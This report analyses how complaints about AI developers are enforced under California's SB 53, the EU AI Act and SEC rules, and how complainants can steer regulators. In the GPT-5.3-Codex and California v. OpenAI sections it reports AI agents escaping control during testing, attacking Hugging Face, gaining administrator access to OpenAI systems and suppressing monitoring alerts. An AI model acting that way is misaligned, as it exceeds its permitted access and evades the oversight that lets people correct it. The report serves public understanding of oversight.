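### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, one of the two groups behind the OpenAI Files, said OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its own developer, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

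The dispute is about when the framework requires the safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers could think the safeguards were required for any internal use of a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

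Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports two replies from critics. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed its reading on the day of the release, before it was accused. But a company's account of what it meant is weak evidence when another reading would put it in breach. Drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the framework would be much better evidence.

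Even under OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish how autonomous the model was. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and had used other tests as substitutes. The published results were mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of one set of multi-stage hacking challenges, and that in other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints. But in OpenAI's own simulated attacks, the model kept making progress through long operations, which the company described as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre also found that it made progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. Without a threshold, no investigator could say whether these results were high enough to trigger the safeguards.

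OpenAI also admitted in the system card that it monitored its staff's use of its models by checking the activity afterwards, and that this did not protect against harm well enough for a formal report on its safeguards for internal use. An investigator who accepted the Midas Project's stricter reading would therefore already have much of the evidence for a breach.

SB 53 has a defence for misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The defence does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. OpenAI might therefore escape a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for failing to comply, although a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

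The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan describes a public accusation but mentions no formal filing with the state. More than nine months later, no penalty, lawsuit or finding related to the accusation had become public. OpenAI says it complied.

All the evidence either side has cited in public comes from OpenAI's own publications or published test results. The attorney general could have obtained the framework's drafts, the minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the date when staff first used the model, but it is unknown whether he asked for them. Refusing to comment protects a company that may have done nothing wrong. If the office has closed the matter, though, it could publish a short letter explaining why, so that other developers learn how the state interprets an ambiguous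 commitment.

### California v. OpenAI

State officials could act on the Hugging Face attack without an insider's complaint because OpenAI had already admitted that its agents were responsible. On 4 August 2026, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, "based on facts already in the public record". They supported their account of poor monitoring with press reports that cited unnamed people familiar with the company's practices. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group of 15 states, they asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show it was able to run them responsibly.

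The request to preserve records was the most useful part of the letter, because the states did not yet have evidence of their own, only press reports. Having fifteen states sign the letter did not make those reports more reliable. Alabama then began to look for evidence itself, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

California was not among the 15. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates the subpoena to October. The state's court filing refers to "subpoenas," so there may have been more than one.

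#### The accusations

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

The state says that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards it uses in its released models. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. METR and Redwood could not examine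 that episode under the terms they had agreed with OpenAI.

The lawsuit rests on two older laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about its safety and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers things that harm a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

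The state does not list SB 53 among the laws it relies on in the complaint's heading, possibly in part because the Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone and so might not count as a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a practice that breaks another law can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

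#### The charge of obstruction

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says the company handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

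Companies can have legitimate reasons to resist such a demand. A full list of security failures might help attackers. OpenAI was also already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on users, so its answers could end up in other cases. But the state needs the full list to judge how serious the problem is. If four of 80 incidents were serious and the state examined 20 chosen at random, it would have a 31% chance of missing all four. If OpenAI chose the 20, the state could not calculate that chance. A judge could settle the dispute by letting the state's experts read the whole list under an order to keep it secret.

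The lawsuit may be the state's best way to get the evidence. Both sides can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and the judge can rule on objections. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. He was therefore still looking for complainants after he had announced his conclusion. That is normal for someone preparing a trial, but a neutral investigator would have asked for information before announcing a conclusion.

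#### What the figure of 80 means

The complaint reveals that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this through its inquiry but had to rely on the company's account. IBTimes UK points out that these were cases OpenAI reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta's office has described the figure less carefully. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA quotes his office calling it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent briefly reaching a forbidden website might count as a loss of control, but few people would put that in the same category as a two-and-a-half-day attack on another company. An investigator who was not trying to win a case would have sorted the incidents by severity or said that this was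 not yet possible.

The state also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. A court can't use that prediction, or Coxon's estimate of the danger, to establish what OpenAI did in July. Dated messages from staff warning that the test environment was insecure would be much stronger evidence.

#### OpenAI's reply

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

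Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, which is a good reason to investigate Anthropic too but doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing. The concern that investigations discourage openness is stronger. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. If prosecutors rely mainly on what a company volunteers, its lawyers will advise it to volunteer less. A legal duty on every developer to report such incidents would reduce the problem, because candid developers would no longer reveal more than their rivals.

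#### Who decides

Bonta chose the target, gathered the evidence and made the accusation. A judge who did none of these things will decide whether OpenAI broke the law. The US Supreme Court required this separation in *Williams*. OpenAI can see the state's evidence and contest it. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. In the latest news of the case, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter the following Sunday.

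The attorney general has competing interests of his own. California elects its attorney general, and voters may reward him for taking on an unpopular company. But the state profits from the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

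In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General also said that he had investigated OpenAI for a year and a half and won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". If the court finds that OpenAI put growth first, people will reasonably ask why those concessions did not prevent it. Auditors would call this a self-review threat. The judge does not face it, which is another advantage of letting a court decide.

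### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but will not take effect until January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The attorney general will be able to sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, and a court will decide the case, as in California. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

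A specialised office could give New York permanent staff who know the developers' systems before a complaint arrives. California has no such staff. The office might also grow close to the companies it deals with every week. If it becomes too lenient, the attorney general can still sue developers.

Illinois has its own law on advanced AI, SB 315. If Congress passed the draft federal bill that Wiblin criticised, complainants could lose these state routes before most had led to a decision.

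### The European Commission

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the sole power to enforce its rules on providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models that other companies build products on. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine these providers began to apply only on 2 August 2026, so there are few examples of their use to judge them by.

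Under Article 89, a "downstream provider", a company that builds a model into its own AI system, may lodge a complaint. The complaint must identify the model's provider, describe the facts, and explain which rules the company thinks the provider broke. A start-up that used Larkfield's model in hospital software could do this. A campaign group that did not build AI systems could not, but it could complain to a national authority about an AI system that used the model, and that authority could ask the Commission to act.

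A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Panel members must be independent of AI providers, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish their interests. The AI Act does not expressly require them to be independent of complainants, so the disclosure of interests is the main protection against a member with close ties to a campaign group.

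People who work for or with a model provider have a third route, an online tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. They can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

None of these routes forces the Commission to open a case, and it can open one without a complaint. It can demand documents and information from the provider. It can evaluate the model if these are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a serious risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The provider may have to give the Commission access to the model through a software connection or even to the source code.

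No US state law described here gives an authority such direct means of gathering evidence. Testing a model has limits, however, in a dispute about conduct. The Commission's experts could measure how well Larkfield's released model hacks, but they would need the server logs to find out which version Larkfield tested in March.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation. The Act does not expressly prevent it from choosing a panel member who helped write the alert, which would make a complainant an investigator. The Commission could easily avoid this by choosing experts who took no part in the alert, and it should say publicly that it will do so.

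The Commission also decides the case. It can require a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

One institution can therefore choose the case, investigate it and impose the penalty. European law accepts this arrangement largely because courts can review the decision afterwards. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed after its own investigation. It found no violation of the right to a fair trial, because independent courts could examine the facts and the size of the fine, not just whether the authority had followed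 correct procedure.

The AI Act provides for a similar review, in which the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider that thinks the Commission ignored evidence in its favour can put that evidence before judges who had no part in the case. But a judgment may take years, and an order to restrict a model normally stays in force in the meantime. The Commission's lawyers and technical staff will also have shaped the file that the judges read. A reviewer inside the Commission who had not worked on the case could catch some mistakes before the Commission makes its decision.

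Court review helps complainants much less. Under the Act, a downstream provider has the right to lodge a complaint but no guarantee of a decision, so if the Commission does nothing, the provider may have no ruling to challenge.

### The 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, the Washington Post published a letter from a group of whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI under a much older law. They wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments and can punish companies that discourage people from reporting wrongdoing to it.

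The whistleblowers said that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegal. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to a whistleblower award, a share of the penalties that the SEC pays to people whose information leads to a successful case. In their letter, they asked the SEC to collect every such agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell current and former staff that they were free to report.

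They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 one such company, the energy firm Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

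OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms that barred departing employees from criticising the company. It had made that change, but this did not fully answer the complaint, because an employee who could criticise OpenAI in public might still have believed that she needed its permission to talk to the SEC.

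Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had given the letter to the Post, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 to ask for the agreements and for evidence that OpenAI had changed them. Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, had written in July about the company's safety commitments and its treatment of critics, and had asked whether it would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. The letters put pressure on OpenAI to explain itself publicly, but the senators had no authority to decide whether it had broken the SEC's rule, and a letter alone could not force it to produce documents.

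The SEC has not publicly charged OpenAI over the agreements. It may have found no breach, decided that OpenAI's changes were enough, or never opened a case. The SEC rarely comments on its investigations, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence it collected. This complaint would have been easier to check than most complaints about AI safety because it required no expertise in AI training. The SEC could have obtained every version of the agreements, compared their wording with the rule, and asked former employees whether the terms had stopped them from reporting.

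### Who acts under each law

| Law | Who may complain | Who must answer | Who investigates, and how | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone, about a critical safety incident; protected employees, about breaches of the law | Developers of the most advanced models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; the attorney general can use subpoenas | A court, if the attorney general sues |
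| California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Anyone can send information to the attorney general | Any business | The attorney general, with subpoenas and, once he has sued, the court's help in getting evidence | A court |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Anyone can send information to the attorney general | Large developers of advanced models | An office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers; the attorney general can investigate | A court, if the attorney general sues |
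| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Downstream providers; the scientific panel, through alerts; insiders, through the whistleblower tool | Providers of general-purpose models | The AI Office, with demands for documents, tests of the model and outside experts | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |
| US securities law | Anyone | Anyone who impedes reports to the SEC, including private companies | SEC staff, with subpoenas once the SEC opens a formal investigation | The SEC or a federal court |

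## How complainants can steer an agency

The Larkfield engineer has no authority over the regulator she wrote to, but complainants can still influence which companies an agency investigates, what it asks them and whether it is willing to close a case. Most writing on regulatory capture is about influence by the regulated industry instead. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing regulatory capture*, define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024) define it more widely, as an attempt by vested interests to exercise excessive influence on any part of a regulatory system. Complainants can also be vested interests, so the wider definition can apply to them.

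Complainants have captured an agency if something they did causes it to repeatedly serve their aims instead of its mandate. An agency that acts on good evidence from a campaign group has not been captured. A useful test is whether it would have done the same if the evidence had come from someone with no stake in the case.

### Five routes

| Route | What complainants do | What the industry does |
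|---|---|---|
| Filling the agenda | Send so many complaints about one developer that staff have no time for the others | Persuades the agency that a subject needs no attention |
| Framing the questions | Word the complaint so that it assumes a breach | Negotiates a scope that leaves out the worst conduct |
| Supplying the only evidence | Hand over the messages that support them | Hands over some logs and withholds the rest |
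| Supplying the staff | Former campaigners join or advise the agency | Former employees join it, or officials hope for a job with a developer |
| Punishing the agency | Accuse officials in public of a cover-up when they decline a case | Threatens to sue, to lobby for budget cuts or to leave the state |

The industry usually wants an agency to do less, so an agency under its influence misses breaches. Complainants usually want the agency to do more, and under their influence it opens weak cases. They can also fill its agenda with their complaints, so that it neglects other developers. This is harder to detect than a weak case, because an accused company will object loudly, while a neglected developer has no reason to mention it.

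Complainants have the least influence over an agency through the evidence they supply, because developers hold the logs and a state with subpoena power can demand them. Complainants and developers are more evenly matched in the influence they gain by supplying staff. The dispute over METR's ties was partly about this kind of influence.

Public punishment is the hardest route to judge, because criticising an agency is also how citizens hold it to account. The watchdog POGO was doing its job when it attacked the Office of Special Counsel for referring so few disclosures. The pressure becomes dangerous when critics demand a particular finding instead of an explanation. Critics who cannot threaten an agency's budget may also look for a legislator who can, since formal controls on agencies sometimes work only if individual legislators step in (Hall and Miler, 2008).

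### Fire alarms and police patrols

Legislatures often rely on complainants by choice. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to pay so little attention to the agencies it supervises. They distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and call for help.

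McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers alarms to patrols, and that what looked like neglect of oversight could be a sensible choice of method. Patrols can cover only a sample of what agencies do, and they spend much of their time where nothing is wrong. With alarms, the groups that keep watch bear much of the cost, and legislators get credit for helping people who asked for it.

Their theory is about Congress and its agencies, but an AI regulator that waits for letters from engineers oversees developers in the same way. This saves money, and it gives complainants a large say in what the regulator investigates. A problem reaches the regulator only if somebody notices it, cares about it and knows whom to tell. The regulator may therefore hear from an organised group every week and never hear about a flaw that does a little harm to each of millions of users.

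This matters more for state regulators. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and the shrinking state-level media follow them less closely. AI companies attract more attention than most businesses that states regulate, but if only two or three groups follow a new office in New York, each will have a lot of influence over what the office hears.

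### Officials who avoid complaints

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003), an economics paper, shows how complaints can distort the decisions of honest officials. In the paper, an official decides whether to give somebody a benefit, such as a residence permit. Applicants will complain if she wrongly refuses them, but not if she wrongly approves them. If her superiors mainly investigate complaints, she can stay out of trouble by approving applications.

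Suppose a screening officer at the AI regulator thinks a complaint is unfounded, and she is right about such complaints 80% of the time. If she wrongly refuses to open a case, the complainant protests, and her superiors review every protest. If she wrongly opens one, the complainant is satisfied, and her superiors check only 10% of these decisions. She therefore has a 20% chance of being caught in an error if she refuses, but only an 8% chance (80% × 10%) if she opens the case, which gives her a reason to open a case she believes is baseless.

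Let *q* be the chance that she is right, *c* the share of protests that her superiors review, and *n* the share of quiet decisions that they check. She has no reason to give in as long as

(1 − *q*)*c* ≤ *qn*

Her superiors could meet this condition by checking 25% of the unprotested decisions instead of 10%, by reviewing only 40% of the protests, or by letting her wait until she was about 91% sure. Prendergast derives the same three responses from his model, in which agencies check too many cases that nobody has complained about, ignore some legitimate complaints, and take too long to decide. These practices look inefficient, but they may make it safe for officials to say no.

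The model assumes that only one party can complain, but an AI developer can protest too once it knows about the case. It may not know about the screening, but it will hear about a ruling against it. The officer who decides whether to open a case will therefore feel pressure mostly from complainants, while the panel that decides how to end it will feel pressure mostly from the developer. Nobody will press the agency at either stage about a breach that hasn't been reported.

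Prendergast also assumes that superiors always find out the truth. He says he does this to exclude "nuisance complaints" from people who know the official was right. AI cases are hard to review, so mistakes are likely. If every refused complainant protested and reviewers wrongly blamed the officer for one in ten of her correct refusals, her risk of being blamed for a refusal would rise from 20% to 28%.

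Complaints are not generally harmful. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) argues that feedback improves decisions when the people giving it want what the agency is supposed to achieve, and can make them worse when they don't. The Larkfield engineer and her regulator both wanted an accurate safety report but disagreed about taking the model off the market, so her protest would be a poor guide to whether the panel chose the right remedy.

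Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes how Prendergast later looked for the effect in the Los Angeles police. Until 1998 the department typically investigated 50% to 70% of complaints against officers. It then began to investigate all of them, made complaining easier and increased the penalties. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. The department dismissed 55 officers for wrongdoing in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997. Narcotics arrests fell by half from 1998 to 2001, and Prendergast describes officers who would "drive and wave" instead of getting out of the car.

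The theory predicts the fall in arrests, because a suspect who avoids arrest does not complain. But the department changed several things at once after a scandal, and Chicago Booth describes no comparison with a police force that kept its old rules. Officers may also have stopped making some arrests that they should not have been making in the first place. Shootings by officers fell by 45% in 1998, which may have been what the complainants wanted.

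### Giving a watchdog a seat at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give complainants more power, in order to prevent capture by the industry. They set out the idea in *Tripartism* (1991) and expanded it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They start from an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator can enforce pollution rules flexibly or strictly, and a firm can cooperate or evade the rules.

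| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, at a cost to the firm of $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Strictness removes 25 more tons of pollution whether or not the firm complies, and evasion saves the firm $1 million whether or not the regulator is strict. If both follow these incentives, 75 tons are removed at a cost to the firm of $3 million. Both would do better if the firm complied and the regulator was lenient, which would remove 100 tons at a cost of $2 million. They can reach that outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly and the regulator is strict only after the firm has evaded. But repeated dealings also give the firm time to win the regulator over. The firm can then evade without punishment, and only 50 tons are removed.

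Ayres and Braithwaite would bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would have the right to see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations with the firm, and sue or prosecute just as the regulator can. It could also punish a regulator who failed to punish the firm. Complainants can use that power to capture an agency, but Ayres and Braithwaite treat it as a safeguard.

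Suppose that winning over a regulator costs the firm $400,000 a year and saves it $1 million. If the firm also has to win over two groups at $400,000 each, the total cost rises to $1.2 million, which is more than it saves. Ayres and Braithwaite add that other groups should be able to compete for the seat, so that a group that sells out risks losing it.

They worry most about what they call the "zealous" group, which demands strictness even when the firm is cooperating. The group hopes for 125 tons, but the firm stops cooperating and the result falls back to 75 tons. The group's leaders may act this way because their members enjoy a fight, or because the leaders serve a "fourth interest" such as a political party. A group excluded from the negotiations may also settle for symbolic victories because it can't get any others.

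The proposed remedy is to give the group more access to the regulator's information. If the group cannot tell whether the firm is cooperating, it will always ask for strictness, because strictness looks 25 tons better whether or not the firm cooperates. With the regulator's information, it can save its anger for firms that evade. A watchdog that sees only a developer's redacted safety reports is in much the same position as a group without that access, and its suspicion may be reasonable given how little it knows.

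There is little evidence on how complainants steer agencies. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Scholz's comparison of workplace-safety enforcement in 34 US states. Enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved, measured by complaints per worker to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. This could mean complaints pull inspectors away from more dangerous workplaces. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that weak enforcement may itself cause workers to complain more, and that the role they propose goes far beyond a right to complain. Both replies are fair, but neither tests the proposal, and in 1991 Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical". The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they do not take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough.

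With more access, a group would be better informed but would still depend on donors who want confrontation. The proposal also concerns how a regulator gets firms to comply, which leaves room for bargaining. Larkfield's tests lasted eight days, and negotiation between the company, the regulator and a watchdog should not change that number. The proposal's right to information is therefore easier to apply to a factual inquiry than its seat at the negotiating table.

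### What a complaint record measures

An agency can also end up in the wrong place without anyone trying to steer it. The number of complaints it sees depends on two things:

complaints seen = breaches × chance that someone reports a breach

Suppose Larkfield and a more secretive competitor each commit ten breaches. Each Larkfield breach has a 60% chance of being reported, and each of the competitor's has a 15% chance. On average, the agency receives 6 complaints about Larkfield and 1.5 about the competitor, so Larkfield looks four times as bad. If the agency assigns inspectors in proportion to complaints, Larkfield gets 80% of them. Even if the competitor committed 30 breaches, it would draw an average of 4.5 complaints, still fewer than Larkfield. If it commits ten and each is reported independently, there is about a 20% chance that the agency receives no complaints about it.

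Staff size alone could produce a gap this large. If each person who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 14% with three witnesses and 60% with 18. But colleagues talk to each other and fear the same managers, so extra witnesses probably add less than this.

A developer's openness also affects how many complaints it attracts. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because of what OpenAI itself had published. A developer with a vague framework is harder to accuse, and it has also made fewer promises to break. Press attention makes a reporter more likely to find a witness, and each published story may encourage another. Secrecy agreements and the dismissal of critics make witnesses less likely to come forward. An agency that ranks developers by complaints therefore rewards some behaviour it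 should discourage.

City complaint lines have the same problem, and researchers have studied it there with far more data. A district that reports few fallen trees may have few of them, or its residents may be less likely to report them. As Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) explain in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, earlier studies either assumed that problems occur equally often everywhere or used outside data to estimate how many to expect. That assumption is often wrong, and good outside data are expensive.

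Liu and colleagues used duplicate reports instead. The first report shows that a problem exists. They then count how many more people report the same problem before the city inspects it, up to a maximum period. Suppose three fallen trees wait 4, 6 and 10 days for an inspector after the first report, and residents send five further reports in those 20 days. The reporting rate is one every four days. If people report at a steady rate, a tree will on average have lain there for four days before the first report. In general,

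reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total days of waiting

and the average delay before the first report is one divided by that rate. The full method also adjusts for the type of problem and the condition of the tree.

They applied it to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. The table gives the estimated average delay before anyone reported a problem with an average-sized tree.

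| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People report serious and visible problems sooner, which suggests that the method measures something real. Liu and colleagues also checked it using storm damage, which happens at a roughly known time. Within the city, people reported problems faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of white residents. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the links with income and race differed.

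The most useful result for a regulator is that the areas of New York that reported problems faster had slightly fewer recorded problems per tree. An official who used the number of recorded problems to judge how readily residents complain would have been misled.

An AI regulator could not simply copy this calculation, because it requires several people to come across the same problem and report it independently, as passers-by do with a fallen tree. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily fit "private" problems such as food poisoning, where the witnesses are likely to talk to each other. The Larkfield tests were private in this sense. If four testers agreed that only one of them should write, the regulator would see no duplicates and would think that people at Larkfield rarely report anything. The method suits failures that many unconnected users can see, such as a released chatbot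 that gives dangerous instructions. An agency that groups identical complaints under one claim should still keep the date of each, because the calculation depends on the duplicates.

### Rivals at the attorney general's door

Rivals can use several of the five routes at once, since they have money, expertise and lawyers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its plan to restructure could go ahead only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, did not block it. In December 2024 Meta, a competitor, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan. It argued that OpenAI should not be allowed to take assets it had built as a charity and use them for private gain. In January 2025 a lawyer for Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, asked both attorneys general to open the charity's assets to competitive bidding. The next month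 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets.

The complaint raised a real question, because someone had to ensure the charity received a fair price. Musk's interest shows most clearly in the remedy he requested, an auction, because he then made a bid. An agency can investigate a rival's claim while treating the rival's proposed remedy with suspicion.

There is little sign that the rivals captured Bonta. His investigation began before either letter arrived, though publicity from Musk's February 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI may have helped put the subject on his agenda. When the investigation ended after a year and a half, in October 2025, Bonta let the restructuring go ahead and did not order an auction.

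In April 2026 OpenAI became a complainant itself when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the two attorneys general to investigate Musk, according to Banker's *OpenAI призова главния прокурор на Калифорния да разследва Мъск* (2026), a Bulgarian report that relays CNBC. Kwon accused Musk of anti-competitive attacks on OpenAI and of coordinating them with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He said the attacks were meant to hand control of advanced AI to competitors that disregard safety. OpenAI sent the letters a few weeks before jury selection in Musk's lawsuit against it, so its timing warrants as much suspicion as Musk's.

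The claim of coordination has some support. OpenAI said in an August 2025 court filing that Musk had acknowledged in sworn answers that he discussed his bid and its possible financing with Zuckerberg. The filing also said that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed up to the bid. This shows contact about a purchase, but not that the two men planned their complaints together. Both companies stood to gain from stopping OpenAI, so they could have written similar letters without coordinating. Drafts exchanged between their lawyers would be much better evidence.

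An agency can also show that it isn't working for one of two rivals by investigating both. In January 2026, California opened its own investigation into sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, as Lyn (2026) notes in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. Three months later, OpenAI asked the state to investigate Musk over a different matter.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

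OpenAI made a similar charge against some of the nonprofits that criticised it. During its lawsuit with Musk, it served subpoenas on at least seven of them, NBC News reported in October 2025. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* describes the one that reached the home of Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project. Johnston says OpenAI demanded every text message and document his group had about the restructuring. It also asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had spoken to, and what the group had told the former employees.

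Kwon defended the subpoenas on X, saying that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time of Musk's lawsuit and that this raised questions about who was behind it. Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. The group's age does not rule out a connection, because 19 months before October 2025 was March 2024, just after Musk first sued. But the timing is weak evidence of one, since the turmoil over Altman's removal a few months earlier could have prompted both the lawsuit and the group's founding.

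Johnston's stronger point is that his group had attacked Musk too, writing that he ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". A front for Musk would have little reason to publish that, and there is no public evidence that Musk paid the Midas Project. OpenAI had a better reason to ask another recipient, Encode, about contacts with Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to halt the restructuring in court, though a group can agree with a rival's legal argument without working for him.

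Outsiders can't see OpenAI's purpose, so they can't tell whether it used the charge to silence its critics. Companies in a lawsuit often demand documents from third parties, and often ask for more than they expect to get. The recipients can ask a judge to narrow the demand. Since the lawsuit concerned the restructuring, OpenAI could argue that documents about it were relevant.

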